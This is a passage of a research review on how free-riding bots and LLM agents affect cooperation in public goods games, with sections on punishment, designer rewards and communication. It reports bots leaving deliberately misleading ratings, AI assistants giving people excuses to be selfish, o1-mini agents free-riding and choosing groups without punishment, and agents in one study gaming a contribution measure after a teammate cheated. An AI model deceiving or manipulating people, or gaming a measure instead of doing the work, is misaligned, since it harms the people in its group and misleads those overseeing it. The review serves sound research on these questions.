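In the most direct experiment so far, a bot that never contributed had no detectable effect on how much the three people in its group gave, but the experiment was too small to detect the modest harm that its figures imply. The evidence is clearer for pairs, where people can see what their partner does. People cooperate less with a machine partner that defects, and afterwards they also cooperate less with another person.

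### One bot among three people

Mutzner and colleagues gave each member of a four-member group 100 tokens a round for ten rounds. The tokens that members put into a shared pot grew by half, and the group split the result equally, so each contributed token returned 0.375 tokens to every member. The 236 participants knew whether the fourth member was supposedly a human or an AI, but not which rule it followed. After each round they saw the group's total contribution and their own earnings, but not how much each member had given.

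The AI label changed how much people gave by an estimated half a token, although Mutzner and colleagues had expected people to give less alongside an AI. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, put any effect of the label below 5 tokens. Afterwards, most people in the AI-labelled groups thought the AI had contributed to the group's success, although it had given nothing in about a third of those groups. People apparently couldn't work out its behaviour from the totals.

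The bot's rule made no significant difference either. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the two other people in the group reduced the effect of the bot's extreme behaviour on each participant. If they are right, a free-riding AI agent is fairly harmless in a mostly human group. But their evidence on the bot's rule is much weaker than their evidence on its label.

### Did the free-riding bot really do no harm?

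The main problem is that Mutzner and colleagues estimated the effect of the bot's rule after adjusting for what the others in the group had given in the previous round. Participants saw only the totals, so the bot could influence them only through what had been given earlier. Adjusting for those contributions could therefore remove the effect they wanted to measure.

With that adjustment, people grouped with a free-riding bot gave 1.1 tokens more than people grouped with a bot that gave everything, with a confidence interval from 4.5 fewer to 6.7 more. We would expect a result near zero here even if the free-riding bot had lowered contributions considerably.

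The same regression also measures how people responded to others' contributions, which the adjustment had held constant. For each extra token the others had given, a person gave 0.14 more in the next round. The paper doesn't define "others' contributions", but of the obvious readings, only the average of all three others, including the bot, fits the rest of the results. It predicts that people would settle at about 42 tokens with a free-riding bot and 47 with a fully cooperative one. The sum of the three contributions would predict about 89 tokens with a fully cooperative bot, when the typical contribution was about 41. The average of the two other people, excluding the bot, would predict slightly higher contributions in groups with a free-riding bot than in groups with a fully cooperative one, but they were slightly lower.

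On that reading, replacing a bot that gives 100 tokens with one that gives nothing lowers the others' average by 33 tokens. Each person then gives 4.7 fewer tokens in the next round. The other two people see that cut as well, and everyone's own lower contribution also carries forward. If *b* is the response to the others' average and *a* is the response to one's own previous contribution (0.28), each person's contribution eventually falls by

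$$\frac{100\,b/3}{1 - a - 2b/3}$$

The table shows the result for the estimated response and for both ends of its confidence interval.

| Response to each token of the others' average (*b*) | Fall per person in the next round | Eventual fall per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.14 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.24 | 8.0 | 14.3 |

The best estimate is therefore that each person gives about 7 fewer tokens with a free-riding bot than with a fully cooperative one, or about 6 fewer if we also count the 1.1 tokens in the free-rider's favour. That is roughly 15% of what people were giving.

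The experiment was unlikely to detect an effect of that size. People's average contributions had a standard deviation of about 21 tokens, and about 80 people met each kind of bot. Even if they had all acted independently, a simple comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 9 tokens or more. They did not act independently, because they played in groups of three, about 27 groups for each kind of bot, and the people in a group saw the same totals and reacted to one another. The regression allows for differences between people but not between groups, so its confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

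Both problems also affect the result for the label, though less seriously. The published interval runs from 3.9 fewer tokens to 2.9 more in the AI-labelled groups, but it comes from the same regression, so it describes a single round with earlier rounds held constant. If a difference of 3.9 tokens recurred every round, it would build up to about 6, slightly more than the 5-token margin. A large effect of the label is still unlikely.

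The experiment does provide evidence against a collapse. When the bot gave nothing, a typical participant saw the other three give about 27 tokens on average, compared with about 61 when the bot gave everything. If people had responded to that gap as strongly as Fischbacher and Gächter's students said they would, contributions would have differed by about 20 tokens, which should have been detectable even in this experiment. So people reacted only weakly to the others' contributions, and not simply because the bot's zero was too diluted to notice.

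Someone deciding whether to add an AI agent to a team is more likely to compare it with an ordinary colleague, who gave about 41 tokens a round in this game, than with a fully cooperative bot. If a free-riding bot replaced that colleague, the group would lose those 41 tokens each round, and each of the three people would eventually give about 3 fewer. The people's reduced giving would then account for less than a fifth of the loss, whereas other members' reactions explained half or more of it in some of the all-human experiments. The group could therefore recover most of what it lost just by replacing the bot.

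### The machine penalty in pairs

In pairs, by contrast, people usually behave differently when they are told their partner is an AI. *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), by Ophelia Deroy and colleagues, reports nine experiments in which people played with either another person or an AI agent. People cooperated less with the AI, even though they didn't mistrust it. They seem to have been more willing to take advantage of a cooperative partner when it was a machine, which is different from withdrawing because they expected it to let them down.

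Being nice isn't enough for an AI agent to escape the penalty. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) tested 1,152 people with agents that had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did, even though they sometimes broke promises they had made before the game. Talking may also help. When Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, let people chat with a partner running GPT-5.2, cooperation began at about the level seen between two people.

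The size of the penalty may also depend on who gets the machine's money. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* reviews the instructions from more than 160 studies and finds that they differ drastically in how they handle the machine's earnings and in what they tell participants about them. If nobody receives a bot's earnings, a person who exploits it hurts nobody. In a mixed group, however, two of the three other members are people, and each of them loses 0.375 tokens for every token someone withholds. This could be one reason Mutzner and colleagues found no penalty, though they did not test it.

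### Does a machine's defection affect how people treat each other?

An AI agent that defects could do harm outside its group if people who have dealt with it then cooperate less with others. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 4,171 people in total. Each person first played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner described as either a robot or another participant. Every partner was actually a program that always cooperated, always defected, copied the person's last move or chose at random. Everyone then played ten more rounds with a real person.

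In the first game, labelling the partner a bot lowered cooperation in both experiments. Someone who would have cooperated half the time with a supposed human would have cooperated roughly a quarter to a third of the time with a bot that behaved the same way. People also cooperated less and less with a partner that always defected.

Both effects carried over to the second game. People whose first partner had been a bot cooperated less with the new, human partner, whatever the bot had done. In the second experiment, this effect would lower a 50% cooperation rate to about 43%. People whose first partner had always defected started the second game cooperating about as much as those whose partner had played at random, but then cooperated less. This gap appeared in the third round in the first experiment and the fourth round in the second, and it lasted. But the benefit of having had a cooperative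 partner had faded by the middle of the second game in the second experiment.

Harrell and Traeger found no sign that a bot's defection carried over any less than a human's. A defecting bot therefore did harm both by being a bot and by defecting.

The second experiment is more convincing than the first. In the first, people were paired with someone from the same condition, so two people who had both just faced a defector could reduce each other's cooperation. Those who had played with a bot were also more likely to suspect that their human partner was another bot. The second experiment paired people regardless of condition, and this general difference in suspicion disappeared. The carry-over was smaller but still present.

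These estimates are probably low. They compare a constant defector with a frequent one, since a partner who plays at random defects about half the time. Harrell and Traeger also adjusted for how much each person had cooperated in the first game, which the first partner had already influenced. The bot's rule in the public goods experiment posed a similar problem, but Harrell and Traeger still found an effect.

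Lower empathy may partly explain the carry-over. In the second experiment, people felt less compassion for a bot partner and made less effort to see things from its side. Controlling for these differences reduced the lasting effect of having met a bot by about a third. But nobody varied empathy directly, so lower empathy may only accompany whatever causes the change.

The public goods experiment roughly tests whether carry-over also happens in groups. After the ten rounds, Mutzner and colleagues had participants play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with someone from their group. About half cooperated, with no clear difference by label or by the bot's rule. But one yes-or-no decision from each of 236 people is much weaker evidence than ten rounds from each of several thousand, and the carry-over from a defecting partner took a few rounds to appear, so a single game could miss it.

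### Bots that leave misleading ratings

People can also react to a defector by cooperating more. Bassanetti and colleagues (2026), in *Stigmergic influence of simple bots on human cooperation in digital environments*, used a game modelled on online product ratings. Five players searched a table of 225 cells with hidden values. In each of 20 rounds, each player opened three cells, earned the values found there, and gave each cell zero to five stars. Everyone then saw which cells had collected the most stars. Rating honestly did not directly lower a player's score, but it helped rivals, and the two highest scorers received more money than the rest.

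In the main experiment, 115 people each played with four bots, which they took for people. The bots' ratings could be honest, uninformative or deliberately misleading. People scored 56% of the maximum with four honest bots and 31% with four deceptive ones. Replacing one honest bot with a deceptive one lowered the score to 48% or less. This drop is mostly direct loss, since false ratings make the table less useful to everyone.

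People left misleading ratings more often the more honest the bots were, and tended to rate honestly or uninformatively when most of the bots were deceptive. Bassanetti and colleagues suggest that deceiving others benefits people most when those others supply good information to exploit, and that people surrounded by false ratings leave some accurate ones for their own later use.

The result comes from only about 13 people in each condition, and four of the five players in every condition were bots. It also depends on players competing for rank, which gives them a reason to mislead that contributors to a public good don't have. Still, it is a reason not to assume that one bad example always leads to more, because how people respond to a defector depends on what they stand to gain by copying it.

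### Expecting AI to make others selfish

An AI can lower cooperation without making a move in the game. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026), people in Bonn played a single round of the four-player game with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. None of the 161 people in the main comparison could use AI. Half knew that no one else in their group could either, and half knew that some of the others might be consulting an AI.

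Participants who thought that others might use AI gave 7.39 tokens on average, compared with 9.53 in the other condition. That is a decrease of 22%. The paper reports 29% because it gives the difference as a share of the lower average. The statistical evidence is modest. Atella-Suri and Kube used a one-sided test for a decrease, as they had planned in advance, and it gave a p-value of 0.042. A two-sided test would not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

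Expecting AI users to free-ride seems to explain little of the two-token drop in what people gave. They expected the others to give only about half a token less, a difference that was not significant, and matching the others exactly would have cut their own contributions by only that much. The amount people thought others would consider appropriate fell more clearly, from 8.64 tokens to 6.61. They also felt less close to group members who might be using AI. The prospect of AI seems to have weakened their sense of obligation more than their confidence in the others.

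Their suspicion of AI advice would have been justified for some models. Atella-Suri and Kube gave two chatbots the same decision 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing in 95 cases. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing in 43 cases and everything in 54.

Such advice can influence people. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had 1,283 participants play a game about a shared risk in small groups, and gave group members AI assistants. Assistants that encouraged cooperation raised contributions, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. Assistants that offered people excuses for being selfish had a larger and much longer-lasting effect, particularly when the assistant adapted its arguments to the person. An AI that never joins the group could therefore do more harm than the free-riding bot did, because it can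 turn several people into free-riders at once.

### Doing a machine's share of the work

At work, people can often make up for a weak colleague by doing the missing work themselves. Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams*, studied this in an online task where each member was responsible for one segment but could help with the others. Algorithms controlled all the teammates and behaved the same way throughout. Some teammates were plainly labeled as artificial, and others had human-like cues.

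People put about 50% more effort into covering for teammates they knew to be artificial than for the human-like ones. The difference held both when pay was fixed and when teams competed. This is the reverse of the machine penalty, and it suggests that people may make up for the loss an AI agent directly causes instead of cutting back their own effort in response.

Getu and colleagues explain the result with a model in which helping is less rewarding when the teammate seems human. Alternatively, people may expect a human colleague to do their share but treat a machine's failure as a fault to work around. Two earlier results would fit this explanation. By the seventh round of Harrell and Traeger's first experiment, people were cooperating more with a bot that always defected than with a supposed human who did the same. In Mutzner and colleagues' study, most participants with an AI-labelled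 bot said they wouldn't blame the AI if the group failed. People may simply be more patient with a machine, though some in the pair experiment may have been trying to coax the bot into cooperating.

This patience protects the group's output but can hide the problem. If colleagues quietly write the notes that the support-desk agent should have written, the shared guide looks fine, and the agent's manager has no reason to fix the agent.

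### Why the results differ

The 2026 review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* concludes that AI does not consistently erode or strengthen cooperation. Three features of the experiments explain much of the difference in their results.

One difference between the pair and group experiments is what people could see. In a pair, a person has only their partner's last move to react to, and knows who made it. In the public goods experiment, people saw only a total that combined the bot's contribution with two others. People who can't tell which member is free-riding can't single out the AI to blame or excuse it. Mutzner and colleagues limit their conclusion to groups that see only totals.

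Another difference is whether people face the machine alone or alongside other people. In a pair, someone who stops cooperating hurts only the machine. In a mixed group, it also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. Trust seems to follow a similar pattern. *Would you trust an AI team member* (2024) found less trust between members in pairs of a person and an AI than in pairs of people, but no difference in team trust in three-member teams. This is supporting evidence at best, because the finding about pairs was exploratory and trust is not the same as contributing.

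The number of machines also matters. Mutzner and colleagues cite a 2025 public goods experiment in which people gave less when they believed all their partners were machines, and only rewards and punishments together could close the gap. More machines also means more potential defectors. If two of the four members were bots that gave nothing, the estimates from the public goods experiment imply that each of the two people would eventually give about 14 tokens less than with two fully cooperative bots, nearly twice the effect of one defecting bot. This assumes that people would respond to a half-machine group as they did to a mostly human one, which nobody has tested.

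These differences don't fully reconcile the Bonn experiment with the public goods experiment. The fall that Atella-Suri and Kube measured is equivalent to about 11 tokens out of 100, well outside the 5-token margin for the effect of the AI label. Their participants played only once and had only their expectations to go on, while people who play ten rounds soon learn what their group gives. The Bonn participants may also have thought it unfair that others could use a tool they couldn't. The fall may also be partly due to chance, because it was close to the threshold. Repeating the Bonn experiment over several rounds would show whether the effect survives once people see how much the others give.

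None of these experiments covers a group of several people who can see that an AI agent is defecting, which may be the most common situation at work. At the support desk, for example, each note carries its author's name, so the three people can see that the agent adds nothing. The results from pairs suggest that they would become less cooperative, perhaps with each other as well as with the agent, but the results on helping suggest that they would write the missing notes themselves. To find out which happens, researchers would need to run an experiment with such a group and show everyone who contributed what.

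## Does punishment stop free-riding, and will AI agents use it?

When people can punish free-riders, they usually contribute more, but the group often loses more from the punishing than it gains. In the main experiment with LLM agents, every model gave more rewards than punishments. Punishment works only on members who respond to losses, and some AI agents may not.

### How much punishment makes free-riding unprofitable?

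In peer punishment, members spend some of their own payoff to reduce another member's. Under a common rule, each token spent removes three from the target. In the four-player game described earlier, a member who gives nothing ends the round with 44 tokens instead of 32. The other three can cancel that gain of 12 by spending 4 tokens between them. If they spend more, the free-rider ends up worse off than if he or she had contributed.

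More generally, a member who withholds *w* tokens gains (1 − *r*)*w*, where *r* is what each player gets back from a token in the pot. If each punishment token removes *k* tokens and the others spend *s* on average, free-riding stops paying when

$$k\,s > (1-r)\,w$$

Since *s* is an average, the others don't have to punish every time. If they punish only half the time, they need to spend more than 8 tokens when they do.

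Punishing a free-rider can gain contributors more than it costs them. A free-rider costs each contributor 8 tokens a round. If the three contributors split the 4-token cost of punishing and the free-rider then contributes everything, each pays about 1.3 tokens and gains 8 in the next round. Even a member who paid all 4 would come out ahead. But each would do better still by letting the other two pay, and someone who contributes but leaves the punishing to others is called a second-order free-rider. Nobody can gain by punishing in the last round, so selfish players who know when the game ends won't punish then. By the same backward reasoning that stops them contributing, they won't punish in earlier rounds either.

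If the free-rider doesn't change, punishment leaves the group worse off. Spending 4 tokens to take 12 from the free-rider destroys 16, so the group total falls from 116 to 100. The free-rider's missing contribution had reduced the total by only 12.

### What happened when people could punish

Selfish players should therefore neither punish nor fear punishment. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) tested this with 112 students in Zurich, who played ten rounds of the four-player game with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group, while others joined a new random group each round.

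In their experiment, each punishment point removed a tenth of what the target had earned that round, not a fixed three tokens for each token spent. The cost per point rose as one person gave more points to the same target. One point cost 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. If three contributors each paid 1 token to give a lone free-rider one point, the free-rider would lose 13.2 of the 44 tokens earned that round, slightly more than the gain from free-riding.

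| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Even in the last round, when nobody could benefit from punishing, 82.5% of members in the groups that stayed together gave all 20 tokens. When punishment wasn't possible, 53% of the same people gave nothing in the last round.

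Much of the effect came from the threat of punishment. When players who had started without punishment moved on to the version with it, contributions jumped in the very first round, before anyone could punish. Actual punishment seems to have raised contributions too. In the groups that stayed together, 89% of those who were punished for giving less than everything gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average, though some might have done so anyway. Even habitual free-riders, who gave nothing in more than half of the rounds without punishment, gave 10 to 12 tokens more when others could punish them.

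The version with punishment also showed players what each person had given, while the version without it showed only the total. Fehr and Gächter (1999), an earlier version of the paper, reports two extra sessions without punishment in which players saw each contribution, and people gave no more than when they saw only the total. Fehr and Gächter also found that free-riding made cooperators angry, and argue that anger makes the threat of punishment credible, since angry people will punish even when they lose money by it. In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) call such punishment altruistic because the punisher pays and other people benefit.

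People also come to prefer groups with sanctions. In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, participants could join a group that allowed punishments and rewards or one that allowed neither. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who later adapted the design for AI agents, people preferred the group without sanctions at first, but about 93% were in the group with sanctions by the end. The average contribution was 18.3 tokens out of 20, and people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. Punishment may not be the only cause of this cooperation, since people who wanted to cooperate could also find each other by switching groups.

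### Punishing the wrong people

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, cooperators who had given more than the others' average were sometimes punished too, though much less. A questionnaire afterwards suggested that some punishers made mistakes, some very generous members thought even above-average contributions were too low, and some wanted to earn more than the others. It also pointed to revenge. Free-riders punished the cooperators they expected to punish them, and people who had been punished in one round punished cooperators in the next, although they couldn't know who was responsible.

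How often people punish high contributors depends on where they live. In 2008, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter compared 16 participant pools around the world and found that in some, people punished high contributors as much as low ones. They call the punishment of high contributors antisocial punishment. In some pools, it was strong enough to cancel the benefit that punishment otherwise brings to cooperation. It was more common in countries where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak.

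Battu and Rahwan point out another problem, that punishment doesn't distinguish between people who give nothing because they are selfish and people who give nothing because others do. This matters a good deal when there is one defector among conditional cooperators. Once the cooperators have cut their contributions, a member who punishes low contributors will be punishing them as well as the defector who started the decline. The cooperators may then retaliate, and Battu and Rahwan note that altruistic punishment is ineffective when its targets can punish back.

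### When does punishment leave the group better off?

Most experiments vary only one or two features of the game, so it is hard to tell which features determine whether punishment helps. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 at once, including group size, number of rounds, the return on contributions and whether members could chat. Its 7,100 participants played in 360 conditions, arranged in pairs that differed only in whether they allowed punishment.

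In the first wave of experiments, punishment raised contributions from 73% of members' tokens to 80%. But it lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. In the second wave, contributions rose by a similar amount with punishment, and efficiency fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop of borderline statistical significance.

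Even a little punishment can cause such a loss. In the four-player game, raising contributions from 73% to 80% adds 5.6 tokens to the pot, which makes the group 3.4 tokens richer. Under the one-for-three rule, a single punishment token destroys 4 tokens, more than the group gained.

The measured effect of punishment varied widely between settings. In the second wave, punishment raised efficiency from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best of 20 settings and lowered it from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst. The true range is probably narrower, since the best and worst of 20 noisy results are partly due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues attribute 37% of the variation between settings to real differences.

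Punishment worked better when group members could chat, and longer games made it more effective only if they could. Chat was also the most important feature in a statistical model that Alsobay and colleagues built to predict how well groups would do with punishment. They scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much the model's prediction error rose. Scrambling the chat feature raised the error by 60%, compared with 18% for the next most important feature, whether tokens started in the pot or in members' own accounts.

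The model's predictions hardly depended on how much a punishment took from its target relative to what it cost the punisher. That is surprising, because in the arithmetic above, tripling the effect cuts the cost of deterrence to a third. Perhaps most people respond to the prospect of any punishment, whatever its size. Alsobay and colleagues also acknowledge that their model may have picked up quirks of the first wave instead of a general pattern.

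Fehr and Gächter's results were more favourable to punishment. Their groups lost money from it at first, but those that stayed together earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round on, and about 20% more by the last round, even though they couldn't talk. One likely reason is that they had more to gain. Without punishment they contributed less than 40% of their tokens, compared with 73% in the newer study.

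Intuition may be an unreliable guide to how adding punishment will affect a team. Alsobay and colleagues asked 500 laypeople and 53 academics to predict the results of the second wave. None of them did better than the model, and the academics did no better than the laypeople.

### Will AI agents punish each other?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave LLM agents the same choice of groups that people had in the 2006 experiment. Each round, agents received 20 tokens that they could contribute and another 20 that members of the group with sanctions could spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward added 1 token to another member's payoff, and each token spent on a punishment removed 3. Agents saw what each of the others had contributed, but their ID numbers changed every round, and they couldn't talk.

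The game multiplied contributions by 1.6. If all seven agents were in one group, each contributed token returned 0.23 tokens to every member, and an agent that contributed nothing gained 15.4 tokens. The other six could cancel that gain by spending about 0.9 tokens each, so they could easily afford to punish.

The table compares people with six of the nine models and settings in the experiment. The last column estimates the number of punishment tokens per agent from the average payoff. Without punishment, that payoff would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 times the average contribution. Rewards don't change the average because they only move tokens between members, but each punishment token destroys 4. Dividing any shortfall by 4 therefore gives the number of punishment tokens per agent, assuming that every reward reached another member.

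| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments for each reward | Average payoff | Estimated punishment tokens per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2006 | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | almost 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 0.7 |
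| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 | under 0.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 2.6 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 0.9 |

Every model rewarded more than it punished, the reverse of what people did. Even so, a model with a low ratio of punishment to reward could punish a fair amount. Llama agents appear to have spent about one token each on punishment every round, though they gave far more rewards. They contributed the most, but GPT-4o agents earned more because they hardly punished. The o3-mini agents, which played only one run, contributed well over half their tokens and still ended with less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. As in the experiments with people, contributions are a poor guide to whether a group is better off.

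The preference for rewards may be sensible, since nobody loses anything if all members reward each other equally. Agents in several of these groups also had little reason to punish, because no Llama, DeepSeek or GPT-4o agent ever gave 5 tokens or fewer. All seven agents in a group ran the same model, so we can't tell from the experiment whether Llama agents would punish a member that never contributed.

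The o1-mini agents free-rode a lot and mostly chose the group where nobody could punish them. One noted that this group had "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation". People in the 2006 experiment moved to the group that allowed punishment. Punishment can do little about free-riders who can leave and still have others to exploit.

It is also unclear whether the threat of punishment affected how much Llama agents gave. Every version of the experiment offered a group with sanctions, so there is no version without punishment to compare against. In single extra runs, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reduced the effect of a punishment token from 3 to 1, or raised its cost from 1 to 3. Either change triples the cost of deterring a free-rider. Llama agents gave 18.8 and 18.5 tokens in these runs, almost the same as before, while o1-mini agents gave 6.1 and 3.3.

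The agents' explanations also suggest that the more cooperative models would probably have contributed without the threat of punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the reasons that agents gave for their contributions. Among the more cooperative models, 91.5% of explanations mentioned encouraging cooperation, and only 13.5% mentioned avoiding punishment. Newer models may well use punishment differently.

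### Can punishment deter an agent that is told to defect?

Punishment can't deter an agent that will give nothing whatever happens, and firm instructions to give nothing can make an LLM agent behave much like that.

Losing tokens to punishment gives an LLM agent a reason to contribute more only if its training or instructions lead it to prefer a higher payoff. Fehr and Gächter's students took home 41 Swiss francs on average, so punishment cost them real money. The agents in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment had nothing to spend their tokens on, and their prompts set no goal and did not say that tokens were worth anything. After a punishment, the next prompt reported how many punishment tokens the agent had received and how much it had lost as a result. These details disappeared from the prompt after five rounds.

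A developer could fix this by telling the agent to earn as much as possible. Punishment could then deter the agent from free-riding, but the same instruction would give it a reason to free-ride whenever it expects to go unpunished.

Punishing a defector that can't change might still be worthwhile if it keeps the other members from copying it. To do that, the punishment has to more than cancel the gain from defecting. The three contributors can cancel that gain by spending a total of 4 tokens, but the defector then ends with 32 and they end with 22.7 each, so defecting still looks like the better choice. To bring everyone level, they have to spend 7.5 tokens between them. All four members then end with 21.5, for a group total of 86, only 6 more than if nobody had contributed. If the defector never changes, the contributors must spend this much every round, so they would do much better to replace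 it if they can.

### Punishing partners who are supposed to be machines

People's behaviour in a mixed group may be easier to influence than the agent's. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which only rewards and punishments together closed the gap between human and machine partners. Nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds in groups of four. The researchers told some participants that their three partners were people and others that their partners were machines. All the partners were in fact people, so any difference between these two sets of participants came from what they believed about their partners, not from how machines play.

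| What members could see and do | How much less people gave with supposed machines, in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See the group total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See each contribution and reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See each contribution and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See each contribution and either reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but by about as much with supposed humans as with supposed machines, so the gap remained.

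The combination is less impressive than it looks in the table. Compared with having only one of the two, having both raised contributions by 1.8 tokens in the supposed machine groups and lowered them by 1 token in the human groups. The drop in the human groups could be due to chance, but it accounts for about a third of the narrowing of the gap between the two kinds of group. The combination's advantage over punishment alone is also uncertain. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts it at 2.2 tokens, give or take 2.5.

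People rarely punished, doing so in 2–3% of their opportunities with supposed humans and about 4% with supposed machines. When only rewards were available, they rewarded supposed humans 73% of the time and supposed machines 47% of the time. Still, the possibility of punishment seems to have discouraged people from giving less. When people could only reward each other, those who had received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to reduce what they gave in the next round, perhaps to see if they could earn the same rewards by giving less. This pattern disappeared when punishment was also possible. Makovi and colleagues noticed it only after looking at the results, so another experiment would need to confirm it.

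Real AI agents might not pose the same threat of punishment. If they punish as rarely as GPT-4o agents did, people who play with them long enough may learn not to fear it.

In some extra groups, Makovi and colleagues told people that just one or two of their partners were machines. These people contributed as much as people in all-human groups, which may be the more useful result for a team with only one AI agent. It agrees with Mutzner and colleagues' finding that labelling one member as an AI makes little difference, and it suggests that such a team may have no machine penalty to overcome. The team would still have to deal with an agent that did defect, and members who see only the group total can't tell whom to punish.

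### Rewards set by the system's designer

Whoever runs a system of AI agents could sanction free-riders directly if they can see each member's contribution. They could take 12 tokens from the free-rider and give 4 to each of the three contributors. The free-rider ends with 32 tokens, the same as when the contributors spend a total of 4 tokens on punishment. But the contributors end with 28 each instead of 22.7, and the group total stays at 116 instead of falling to 100. No member has to volunteer to pay for punishment, and none can use it to take revenge. Even if the free-rider never changes, the contributors get back half of what its free-riding cost them.

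Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, apply a similar idea to teams of language models. The models work on a problem one after another, and each sees either the previous model's answer or all the earlier ones. The last model's answer counts as the team's. Each agent's reward is

$$R_i = -\ell_i + \frac{\rho}{n}\,C - P\,[C<B] + \gamma\,\frac{c_i}{B}\,C$$

Here *ℓ* is the agent's own effort, such as the text it generates, *C* is the score of the team's answer and *n* is the number of agents. The second term is an equal share of the team's success. The third is a penalty *P* that applies only if the team's score falls below a pass mark *B*. The last term is a bonus that grows with both the agent's own score, *c*, and the team's. The designer chooses *ρ*, *P* and *γ*.

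Liang and colleagues prove that if these three are large enough, the game has only one equilibrium, in which every agent contributes and the team passes. One of their conditions is that an agent's equal share of an improvement in the team's score must be worth more than the effort of producing it. The last agent, whose answer is the team's, would therefore gain by working hard even without the bonus. In a public goods game, an agent's share of the benefit from its contribution is worth less than the contribution. So the proof depends partly on a shared reward generous enough to remove the usual reason to free-ride, which a designer can provide but the other members of a group cannot.

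Unlike tokens lost in a game, these rewards also train the agents. Liang and colleagues use them to teach a small network to adjust how each language model generates its answers. On school mathematics problems, teams of three small models solved 74–79% without the method and 93–96% with it. On general-knowledge questions, the gains ranged from 1 to 12 percentage points.

It is less clear that the method reduced free-riding. One model, Qwen3-8B, solved 89% of the mathematics problems alone, so the teams without the method did worse than their best member. Training may have taught the models to work in sequence rather than to try harder. Liang and colleagues also assume that a language model always produces some useful answer, which rules out a member that contributes nothing. They did not test a team with a fixed defector, and their method couldn't train an agent that another company controls.

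A designer can sometimes use rewards without training the agents. The bonus for sharing information that worked so well on Yadav and colleagues' o3 agents only changed the rules of the task. But Battu and Rahwan note that central control requires resources even when nobody is free-riding, and that a central authority may misjudge members because information gets lost before reaching it.

The designer also has to measure what each agent contributes, and agents may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the work. Most of the agents in Vaid's study did this after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheating.

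## Does communication protect cooperation from a defector?

People in groups cooperate much more when they can talk, even if nobody can enforce their promises. Talking also uses up very little of what the group earns, whereas punishment destroys part of it. Talking works less well against a member who promises to cooperate and then doesn't, unless the others can see who broke the promise and respond. Discussion also helps AI agents share a resource, but one greedy agent can still ruin a group that talks.

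### Why talk helps when nobody has to keep a promise

In theory, talk should make no difference in a public goods game with a known last round. A selfish player would promise 20 tokens and give none. The others would expect this and ignore the promise. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person in a group that can talk cooperates more than about 84% of people in groups that can't. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages. AI agents usually exchange text, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to mixed groups. The effect was stronger in larger groups, and there was no clear difference between talking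 before a repeated game and talking during it.

*Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) gives three reasons why talking helps groups cooperate. Members can work out which joint plan earns the most. They can agree on what each of them will do, and come to trust each other when they see most members keeping the agreement. If they meet again, they can also scold the group for breaking it.

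Knowing the best plan isn't enough to sustain cooperation. Ostrom's chapter describes a 1995 experiment in which Moir told players exactly what would earn their group the most. They changed their behaviour for one round and then went back to taking too much. Isaac, McCue and Plott found much the same in a public goods game in 1985.

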